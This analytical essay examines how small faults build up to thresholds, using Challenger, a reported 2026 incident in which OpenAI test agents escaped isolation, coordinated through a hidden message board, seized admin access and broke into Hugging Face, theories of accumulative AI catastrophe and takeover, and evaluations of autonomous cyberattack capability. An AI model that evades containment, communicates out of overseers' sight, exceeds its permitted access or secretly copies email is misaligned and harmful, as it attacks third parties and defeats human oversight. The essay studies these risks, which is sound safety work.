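Investigators look for warning signs after they know the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Organisations that never have a disaster may also have files full of accepted faults. The Columbia board counted 3,233 waivers for shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the craft, and nearly all of those parts went on working. Studying only organisations that failed is the same mistake as looking for warning statistics only in systems that collapsed. Vaughan accepted much of this objection. She argued that signs that look obvious now were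 mixed, weak or routine to the engineers, who received them one at a time.

The best reply to the charge of hindsight is to use only evidence that people had, or could have had, before the outcome. On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers mainly compared damaged flights with one another. Some had been cold and some warm, so temperature seemed to matter little. But the files also covered the undamaged flights. Crews had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights. All four flights with joints colder than about 18°C had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is about one in 250. Choosing the dividing line afterwards makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, but people could have made the comparison before the launch.

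Experiments avoid hindsight in another way, by controlling which outcome each participant hears about. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported that people judged the manager of a space mission that escaped failure by luck much as they judged one whose mission succeeded. They were harsher when the same decisions ended in failure. This supports Vaughan's view that a near miss can reassure people when it should worry them.

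The reply doesn't show how often accepted faults end in disaster, since nobody has a fair sample of organisations that accepted them. When an organisation moves a limit each time a result exceeds it, that is therefore a good reason to investigate, though it gives little basis for predicting an accident.

### OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, trains and tests agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. It runs many of them in environments meant to keep them off the internet. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, some of these agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to do better on the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes what its staff had seen beforehand.

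In May, agents in training were given tasks they could not complete because they could not access the files they needed. Some looked for ways around the restrictions, and some began leaving notes for other agents on a shared internal service. By 26 May, agents had used that service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the notes and cases of forbidden access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the service to exchange notes and move through the network, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity knocked the service out on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, closed the routes the agents had used, and let the tests resume on 7 July. Within a day agents were on the internet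 again, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the break-in public, OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

Two outside groups examined the attack: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own response, so the account of the missed warnings relies on OpenAI's own statements.

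### A shrinking margin or separate faults?

In July OpenAI's staff mostly treated what they found as separate faults. They repaired a compromised service, reported the flaw to the service's maker and restarted the tests. This made sense as security work, because the agents later got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about. But the repair did not change the agents. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know that the agents had improvised a message board, or understand why communication between the agents mattered.

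The company's later analysis suggests that a harmful tendency was building up in the model most responsible for the attack. During one of its training runs, agents probed parts of the system outside their task more often, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Some agents were rewarded for results they had obtained in these ways, which makes a model more likely to do the same again. Each rewarded shortcut did little harm at the time, but the tendency remained in the model after staff had blocked the route the agents had used.

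The conditions that set agents looking for a new software flaw had been present for two months before the July attack, although OpenAI calls the incident the product of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It names impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. All three had appeared together in May, according to the company's own chronology, and the first two are hard to call rare. In the hacking test, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The July attack also needed a new software flaw, which was a matter of chance.

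The first public statements pointed more towards an isolated fault. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) summarised an update of 28 July in which OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models. The August report describes a different internal model that regained administrator access on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number shows that the fault was not isolated, though it doesn't prove that incidents were becoming more frequent, because the company had started searching its old records.

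Turner's account fits these events best. One team had seen the notes in May, responders saw them again in June, and those who approved the July repairs apparently did not connect the two. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) adds another piece of scattered knowledge. Staff using an internal model built for long tasks had found that it kept looking for ways past its restrictions where earlier models gave up. They suspended access, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access some weeks before the post. The post appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, and says that steps can each look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

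The evidence for normalised deviance is thinner. The 27 June advice to let the test continue resembles an acceptance in Vaughan's sense, but there is no sign that anyone later cited it as a precedent. Vaughan could reconstruct NASA's reasoning from years of review documents. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, complains that OpenAI published no comparable record of what its employees were thinking. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff considered the notes harmless, had seen too many false alarms, or were reluctant to interrupt the work.

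Hindsight can also make OpenAI's early signs look more predictive than they were. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. If most developers had such records but no break-ins, OpenAI's early signs would have been poor predictors. But the other companies are not a clean comparison group, because Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The stronger point against OpenAI, which doesn't depend on comparing companies, is that its staff knew on 5 July that agents had taken control of a shared service, and the tests restarted two days later.

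Later events do not all belong to one build-up. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. *‘Significant loss of control’*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes the company as saying that training to resist malicious instructions may have caused the behaviour. Two days earlier, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI over at least 80 alleged incidents. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says that every large developer faces these risks.

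### Were the pauses in time?

OpenAI acted too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which began 46 days after agents first reached the internet through the shared service and 14 days after the June alarm. It stopped the hacking tests on 19 July and shut down all work with the main model on 25 July. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned runs on hold, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. The company told Axios that its new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach.

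A pause that comes too late to prevent one failure may still help prevent the next. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, so the summer's work had not closed every way out. OpenAI says it contained the incident, and this time it paused training of its most capable models. It set teams of agents to search for other ways out, and they found unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. This was a much better response than the one in early July, because staff looked beyond the latest fault while the company still had some margin of safety, and used the time to increase that margin.

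It is less clear that the pause reduced the accumulated risk. Most of the repairs OpenAI described in October were to the systems that contain the models. Its August plan also includes training the models to stay within bounds, but the company has not published figures showing that they have become less likely to look for ways out. In late October, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several further weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

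OpenAI's new rule for alarms may matter more than either pause. The company now expects on-call teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious warning is false. This puts the burden of proof on staff who want to continue, whereas before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers found themselves having to prove that flying was dangerous. OpenAI calculates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it designed that monitoring after learning what to look for.

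The rule will be hard to keep if most alarms are false. OpenAI has already written that its stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Former employees told reporters that managers had for years cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Those complaints mainly concerned theft of the company's technology, and OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection. But the employees described the same pressure that is in Rasmussen's model. Every pause that proves unnecessary will give managers a reason to relax the rule.

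## The claim that small AI harms could add up to collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that AI harms too small to endanger society as a whole might do so if enough of them add up. The break-in at Hugging Face was a harm of this size, as is a single scam, fake video or round of layoffs. The paper is about existential risk, the risk that humanity will die out or suffer a decline from which it can never recover.

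Most writing about existential risk from AI imagines a sudden event. In a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized, a superintelligent system seizes the world's resources to make paperclips, and humanity does not survive. Kasirzadeh calls the view behind such stories the decisive hypothesis. Under her own accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary AI systems cause smaller disruptions in areas such as finance and the news. These disruptions worsen one another and gradually weaken society's resilience, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor.

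Kasirzadeh cites the philosopher Toby Ord as a supporter of the decisive view. In the passage she quotes, he says an existential catastrophe is a single event rather than a combination of events, and must be "the decisive moment of human history". But Ord's definition describes the catastrophe, and her hypothesis is about its causes. The Kosi had a decisive moment on 18 August 2008, after silt had built up for 45 years. A trigger that brought permanent collapse would also be a decisive moment, so Ord could accept much of her hypothesis without giving up his definition.

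In the accumulative hypothesis, the contributions are the disruptions, and the stock is the resilience that society has lost. The drains are whatever restores resilience, such as retraining workers, securing networks or rebuilding trust in elections. The threshold is the loss of resilience at which a trigger could cause permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh does not estimate this threshold, but suggests that later work could do so using risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring. She also does not propose a unit for measuring resilience.

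### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after the elements it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

In one scenario, AI assistants run much of daily life by 2040. Fakes and propaganda tailored to each person have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Governments watch people so closely that many censor themselves, and AI systems subject some groups to unfair scrutiny. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into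 American and Chinese blocs.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already destabilised, and protests and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people trust each other and their governments too little to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors under the strain. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

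The trigger in this story is much larger than the hypothesis requires. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, just as a flow at 15 per cent of the design limit was enough on the Kosi. An attack that blacked out three continents would also be a disaster for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage in the scenario comes from the years of accumulated harm. A better illustration would be a kind of failure that society had already survived once, but that did much more damage the second time.

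The scenario is also weak on why the collapse would be permanent. To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. This is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread, but the world's economies recovered from the pandemic. A permanent collapse would need something to prevent recovery, as phosphorus from the mud keeps a lake turbid. War might do so, but Kasirzadeh does not explain how it would last or why the survivors could not rebuild.

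### Whether repair keeps up

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a more concrete account of how one harm could worsen others. By a polycrisis he means a set of harms that do much more damage together than they would separately. He describes four ways in which AI could reduce society's ability to cope with problems in general:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments.
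- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and patience, as COVID-19 did in Britain's health service.
- Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and so have less reason to repair it.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

Harms that merely happen at the same time can interact in this way without building up. Harms build up only when they leave something that lasts, such as distrust, lost skills or a government that has run out of money.

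Even lasting damage need not lead to collapse if people repair it fast enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI does 10 units of new damage a year and people repair a quarter of all outstanding damage each year. The damage then levels off at 40 units, where a year's repairs equal a year's new damage. But suppose that damage also weakens repair, so that the fraction people repair falls steadily from a quarter when there is no damage to nothing at 200 units. If D is the outstanding damage, the yearly repair is

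0.25D(1 − D/200),

which is never more than 12.5 units.

| New damage each year | Where damage levels off if repair stays at a quarter | Where it levels off if damage weakens repair | Sudden extra damage that would then start a runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 23 | 155 |
| 10 | 40 | 55 | 89 |
| 12 | 48 | 80 | 40 |
| 13 | 52 | never | none needed |

If damage weakens repair, raising the yearly damage from 5 units to 12 reduces the shock needed for runaway damage by about three quarters, so a modest shock could be enough. At 13 units a year, damage grows without limit even without a shock. If repair instead stays at a quarter, society lives with somewhat more damage but has no tipping point.

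Kasirzadeh assumes that society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as disruptions accumulate, and Bales's four mechanisms are reasons to expect this. But harm can also strengthen that capacity. Bales gives the example of a dramatic AI accident that leads to careful regulation, which prevents other harms. He sets such cases aside because he wants to explore how things could go badly wrong. This is a reasonable way to study a danger, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is.

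Bales also connects the two hypotheses that Kasirzadeh contrasts. A society in polycrisis might already have handed much of its power to AI systems, and might be too divided to respond if they tried to seize the rest. Years of smaller harms could therefore make a sudden AI takeover easier, even if one would fail today.

### Small harms and harmless acts

Most of the contributions Kasirzadeh describes are harmful in themselves, though small compared with the collapse of civilisation. Someone who loses their savings to an AI-assisted scam suffers immediately, whereas one season's silt hurts nobody when it settles.

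The case for preventing small AI harms such as scams doesn't depend on the accumulative hypothesis. A farmer can say that his fertiliser would do no damage if everyone else stopped using theirs, but a scam harms its victim whatever other people do. If the hypothesis is true, the scam is worse than it appears, because it also slightly raises the risk of collapse.

Victims also notice the harm done to them. They complain, sue and vote, which creates pressure for repair that is absent when silt builds up. Obvious harms are therefore less likely to accumulate unopposed than acts that seem harmless at the time.

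In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a less obvious case, in which someone repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible and breaks no rule. But over many conversations the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps supporting the same story, until the user finds it harder to consider another. A tester who checked the replies one by one would find nothing wrong. Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for people's tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because they look for dramatic events or single bad outputs.

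The gradual buildup might be in the user's reliance on the assistant or in the personal details it has stored. Details that seem trivial separately can reveal much more when a system combines them. A friend who disagrees with the assistant reduces the user's reliance on it, and a user who deletes its memory removes the stored details.

Most of the evidence Li and colleagues cite comes from social media. One study found that people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. Another found that the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others, and weak or absent for the rest. Li and colleagues do not claim that repeated use of AI is harmful, and they cite research in which people felt less lonely after using AI companions. Their account also does not include a threshold or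 a collapse. To connect it with Kasirzadeh's, someone would have to show that changes in many individual users leave institutions less able to cope with a crisis.

### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that happens without any sudden failure. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to spread ideas. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output has gone to pay for labour for more than a century. If AI does most of the work, that dependence disappears. The paper compares this to states that live off oil revenue, whose governments need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

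Each step towards this outcome may benefit the people who take it. A company lowers its costs, a government office answers letters faster, and a lonely person gains a patient companion. These contributions are closer to harmless than those Kasirzadeh describes. The quantity that builds up is the influence that has passed from people to AI systems, and when people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to defend it in others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying against limits to it.

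Some remedies could make matters worse. If a government supports everyone who loses their job to AI, those people come to depend on the state for their income just as it stops depending on their taxes, so they lose a source of political power.

The process has no trigger, and the economy could grow throughout. But it may have a threshold beyond which people can no longer recover their influence. Strikes would have little effect if companies did not need workers, and AI-run security forces might stop protests before they began. Society might cross this threshold without anyone noticing.

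Kulveit and colleagues explain better than Kasirzadeh why the damage might be permanent. They argue that people would lose the means of reversing it. But their argument requires AI that can replace people in almost every important role. If essential work still needed many people, those people would keep some bargaining power.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts leave out resistance and correction. He writes that all the feedback in them reinforces the risks, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects strikes, political movements and new laws. His examples include the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 and the recent strikes in creative industries over the use of AI. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths,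 which would make a single worldwide outcome less likely.

This is unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which does consider resistance. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it. They discuss revolution, the slow growth of cultural defences against new technologies, and the hope that states, markets and culture will keep one another in check. In each case they give reasons to think the protection would weaken, though Jedlička may find those reasons unconvincing. They also propose ways to measure and preserve human influence.

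He has a better case against Kasirzadeh. She allows for temporary recoveries in a diagram and notes in a footnote that negative feedback, which counteracts a change, can contain a crisis up to a threshold. But resistance never helps in her story. Citizens who oppose surveillance provoke more of it, companies block the taxes that would have paid for a basic income, and the protests after the blackouts add to the chaos.

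Jedlička's objection has some force against Kulveit and colleagues too, because AI can suppress a revolt only once a government has automated its security forces. Until then, the government still depends on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could insist on limits. Whether they would depends on how early they felt the loss. In one trajectory Kulveit and colleagues sketch, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before full automation, so workers might see little reason to resist while they still had the power to.

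The historical examples show that people resist, but not that resistance changes the outcome. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, that gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a government which crushed an uprising could delay change for decades. He also warns that past societies' success in correcting themselves may be a poor guide to coping with AI more intelligent than people.

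Conflict over AI can add to the build-up of harm as well as reduce it. Jedlička imagines one political bloc that depends on AI for its living and another that AI has impoverished, with possible violence between them. This path would be less smooth than either of the accounts he criticises, but it could damage resilience just as much. Repair depends on resistance that leads to working institutions, such as a law, a union agreement or a safer product.

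### Evidence from people and from a model

Researchers have measured some of the effects that could weaken repair. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), an essay for a student risk-management prize at Cambridge, gathers several of these studies. In one experiment with 1,372 participants, about 80 per cent followed an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong, and the advice made people more confident whether or not it was correct. In another, 758 consultants did better work with AI on tasks that suited it, but their performance fell by 19 percentage points on tasks that did not. An observational study found that endoscopists, who examine the digestive tract with a camera, lost skill after working with AI, and Hatmi says the skill did not return when they stopped using it.

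These studies make it plausible that relying on AI leaves people less able to catch its mistakes. Only the endoscopists' lost skill looks like a stock that can build up, since following bad advice once need not have a lasting effect. None of the three studies measured how well an institution or a society recovers from a shock.

Hatmi's own simulation concerns a different danger, which is that people who rely on the same AI make the same mistakes. Suppose that staff make n decisions, that each is wrong with probability p, and that the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of the total number of errors is then

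np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

In an example with invented numbers, 200 decisions are made each quarter, 20 per cent of them are wrong, and the correlation between errors (ρ) is 0.02. The average quarter has 40 errors, and a quarter two standard deviations worse than average has about 65. If AI lowers the error rate to 12.4 per cent but raises ρ to 0.2, the average falls to about 25 errors, while a quarter two standard deviations worse than average now has about 84.

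The simulation applies this idea to a company of 200 employees with varied skills and ways of thinking. Hiring software gradually selects people who think alike, and employees follow AI more often over time. Conditions are normal in 92 per cent of quarters. In the other 8 per cent, AI can do fewer tasks well and a shock hits the company at the same time. Hatmi bases the 8 per cent on how often IT projects fail catastrophically. In a company that takes no precautions, average errors fall by 38 per cent and output rises by 54 per cent, but the 99th percentile of quarterly losses, a level exceeded in only one quarter in a hundred, rises by 56 per cent.

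These figures come from a model, not from observations of companies. Hatmi calls it a stress test rather than a forecast, and admits that the link between similar ways of thinking and shared errors is an inference from controlled experiments. The result probably depends heavily on the assumption that AI fails in the same quarter as the shock. If each happened independently in 8 per cent of quarters, both would happen together in only 0.64 per cent of quarters, which is too rare to determine the 99th percentile on its own.

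The simulation also gives only weak support for a build-up. Average skill does fall steadily lower, from 0.591 to 0.490 over 20 quarters. But when Hatmi varied the speed of this decline over its full range, the worst-case loss changed by only about 3 per cent, compared with 13.7 per cent when he varied how far the company relied on a single AI system. Shared mistakes can be dangerous on the first day that everyone uses the same system, before anything has accumulated.

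A failure of this kind happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 78 minutes. Hatmi cites an estimate that it cost the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, $5.4 billion. The failure was sudden and international, but society recovered. Comparable failures in later years could show whether recovery is becoming harder.

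### What would count against the hypothesis

No observation could refute the claim that small AI harms might one day add up to collapse. But researchers could test the stronger claim that AI harms are making society slower to recover from shocks. For example, they could compare how long hospitals take to restore services after similarly severe cyberattacks in places that use AI heavily and in similar places that use it less. If AI use grew for a decade and recovery became no slower in the places that used it most, that would be evidence against the stronger claim. A decade without a disaster would be much weaker evidence, because the Kosi had 45 quiet years before its disaster.

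Evidence that the effects of most AI harms soon fade would also count against the hypothesis. After a disinformation campaign, surveys could show whether trust returned to its earlier level, and after layoffs, tax records could show whether workers found jobs with similar pay. Disinformation campaigns are one of the routes in the MISTER scenario, and Bales judged in early 2025 that they had plausibly had little effect on election results so far, though he added that this could change as AI improves.

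The strongest evidence against the hypothesis would be that harm leads to better repair, because the hypothesis depends on harm weakening repair. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its rule for responding to alarms. If such corrections became routine across the industry, and later incidents did less damage despite wider use of AI, repair would be keeping up. The number of reported incidents would be a poor measure of this, since better monitoring also finds more of them.

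To track gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring labour's share of national output, AI's own share, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. Their argument would look weaker if AI took over a large part of today's work while labour's share stayed near 60 per cent and voters still won laws that AI companies opposed. Rising wages alone would be weak evidence against it, because wages also rise at first in the scenario where people eventually lose their influence.

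## Do compute and capabilities build up to a threshold?

The accumulative hypothesis is about damage to society. A separate claim is about the AI models themselves and doesn't require any damage along the way. Developers make each model somewhat more capable than the last, and many improvements in a row add no dangerous ability. Then one more improvement, no larger than the others, produces a model that can do something dangerous that its predecessors could not.

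The contributions are training runs and improvements in method, and the stock is the chips, data and know-how that remain after each run. The threshold is the capability at which a model can complete a dangerous task. The trigger is someone giving a model that task, or the model attempting it unasked, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

The claim is true only if a small gain in capability sometimes causes a large increase in danger. That could happen if abilities appear suddenly, or if they grow smoothly but harm rises steeply with them.

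### Growth in compute and capability

*Trends in AI*, which the research organisation Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The 90 per cent interval is fourfold to sixfold. At the central rate, training compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations.

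Capability has no natural unit, so Epoch combines the results of many tests into one index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models have gained only 6 points a year. Training compute is therefore an incomplete measure of what is building up, because changes of method can also add capability.

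A threshold is possible even though the index has risen in a straight line. The index measures test performance, and a steady gain in test performance could take a particular dangerous task from impossible to easy within a year.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. It argues that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, when asked to do arithmetic with small numbers, such as adding two three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities emerged in this way, a developer could find none in one model and have no warning that the next would have them.

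Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from the scoring. A test that accepts only an exact answer gives no credit for four correct digits out of five. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets all five right with probability p⁵. When p rises from 50 to 90 per cent, p⁵ jumps from 3 to 59 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, and the improvement became gradual. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching could make steady progress look like a jump.

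Researchers then tried to predict when abilities would appear. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Shengding Hu and colleagues had small models attempt each task a huge number of times, which revealed success rates too low for ordinary tests to detect. They used these rates to predict a larger model's score on a coding test almost exactly. But they also found an ability that grew faster than the usual formulas predict, so better measurement did not remove every surprise. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to tell whether models with up to four times the compute could do it without that training. At Epoch's growth rate, compute increases fourfold in about ten months, so this method gives at most about that much notice.

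In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues reported a result that complicates both sides of the dispute. They trained the same kind of model many times, changing only the random numbers used to start training. On some tasks the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not. The share that had learned it rose smoothly with model size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could see an abrupt jump. Developers usually train only one because large runs are so expensive.

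The causes of sudden abilities remain unsettled. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites both Hu's measurements and a theory that these abilities come from circuits competing inside the network. Most of this research suggests that a developer can often predict an ability some way ahead, as long as the test records more than passes and failures.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

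Schaeffer and colleagues used the formula for exact answers to argue that many apparent jumps in capability result from how tests are scored. Smooth progress can also lead to a real threshold under the same formula. Suppose a harmful task takes 32 steps, a model succeeds at each with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt. The model then completes the task with probability p³².

| Success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
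|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

If a task does harm only when every step is completed, raising the success rate per step from 80 to 90 per cent hardly changes the chance of harm. Raising it from 90 to 98 per cent increases that chance from 3 per cent to 52. A score that gives partial credit would therefore make the danger seem to grow more gradually than it does. The score is still useful as a warning, because the average number of steps completed more than doubles between 80 and 90 per cent, while the chance of completing the whole task is still close to zero.

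Halving a model's error rate at each step doubles the length of task it can complete. A model completes half its attempts when the number of steps is about 0.69 divided by the chance of an error at each step, which gives about 34 steps at an error rate of 2 per cent and about 69 at 1 per cent. Akshit Sinha and colleagues make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) and warn that progress on short tests can seem to be slowing down just as the length of task a model can manage is growing fastest. They also found that real models depart from this formula, because a model that has already made mistakes becomes more likely to make others. Models that reasoned before each answer were much less prone to this.

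A model's ability to recover from errors matters even more. If it detects each failure and gets one independent second try, a success rate of 90 per cent per step becomes 99 per cent, and the chance of completing the task rises from 3 per cent to 72 per cent. A system that locks out an attacker after the first mistake removes that benefit.

Repeating the whole task also lowers the threshold. At 90 per cent per step, a model has a 3.4 per cent chance of completing the task in one attempt, but about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. At 80 per cent per step, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is only about 8 per cent. This calculation fails if the model lacks a skill that one of the steps requires, because every attempt will then stop at that step.

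### The simulated network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has a test of almost exactly this form, called The Last Ones. It is a simulated company network in which a model must carry out a 32-step cyberattack without human help. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps are grouped into nine milestones, and models get credit for partial progress.

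That credit made the improvement visible long before any model finished. Folkerts and colleagues (2026), who designed the test, reported that average progress rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o (2024) to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In those attempts, the models could process 10 million tokens, which are words or word fragments. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished. In April, Anthropic's next leading model averaged 22 steps and became the first to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

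UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart, jointly tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and compared it with GLM-5.2. Both models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The third column in this table uses each model's average to calculate how often it would finish if all 32 steps were equally hard.

| Model | Average steps | Expected finishes in 10 attempts | Actual finishes |
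|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 4.6 | 3 |

The formula predicts that about ten of these 40 attempts would finish, but only four did. The most likely reason is that some of the later steps are harder. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. If a few hard steps hold models back, a model that learns to pass one of them can improve more abruptly than the formula implies.

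However, ten attempts is a small sample. A model that finishes 26 per cent of the time would still fail all ten about one time in 20, so Opus 4.6 may have been closer to finishing than its score suggests. The rise in average steps from 16 to 22 is better evidence of progress than the rise in finishes from zero to three.

Later results make it unlikely that the overall trend is due to chance. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 times out of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 times. In July, an early version of Claude Opus 5 finished 8 times out of 10, according to AISI findings reproduced in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In less than six months, the best models had gone from never finishing to usually finishing.

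AISI saw faster progress on shorter hacking tasks too. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The two models solved nearly all the longest tasks in the set, so the test could no longer measure them well.

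A model that finishes the simulated attack might still be unable to break into a well-run company. Nobody defends the simulated network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences, so a model can fail and try again. A newer simulation, Doing Life, adds some basic protections, including antivirus software on every machine, but nobody acts on the suspicious activity that the software records. The best attempt so far, by Opus 5, reached step 22 of 23. It would score 96 per cent if partial progress counted and zero if only a finished attack did.

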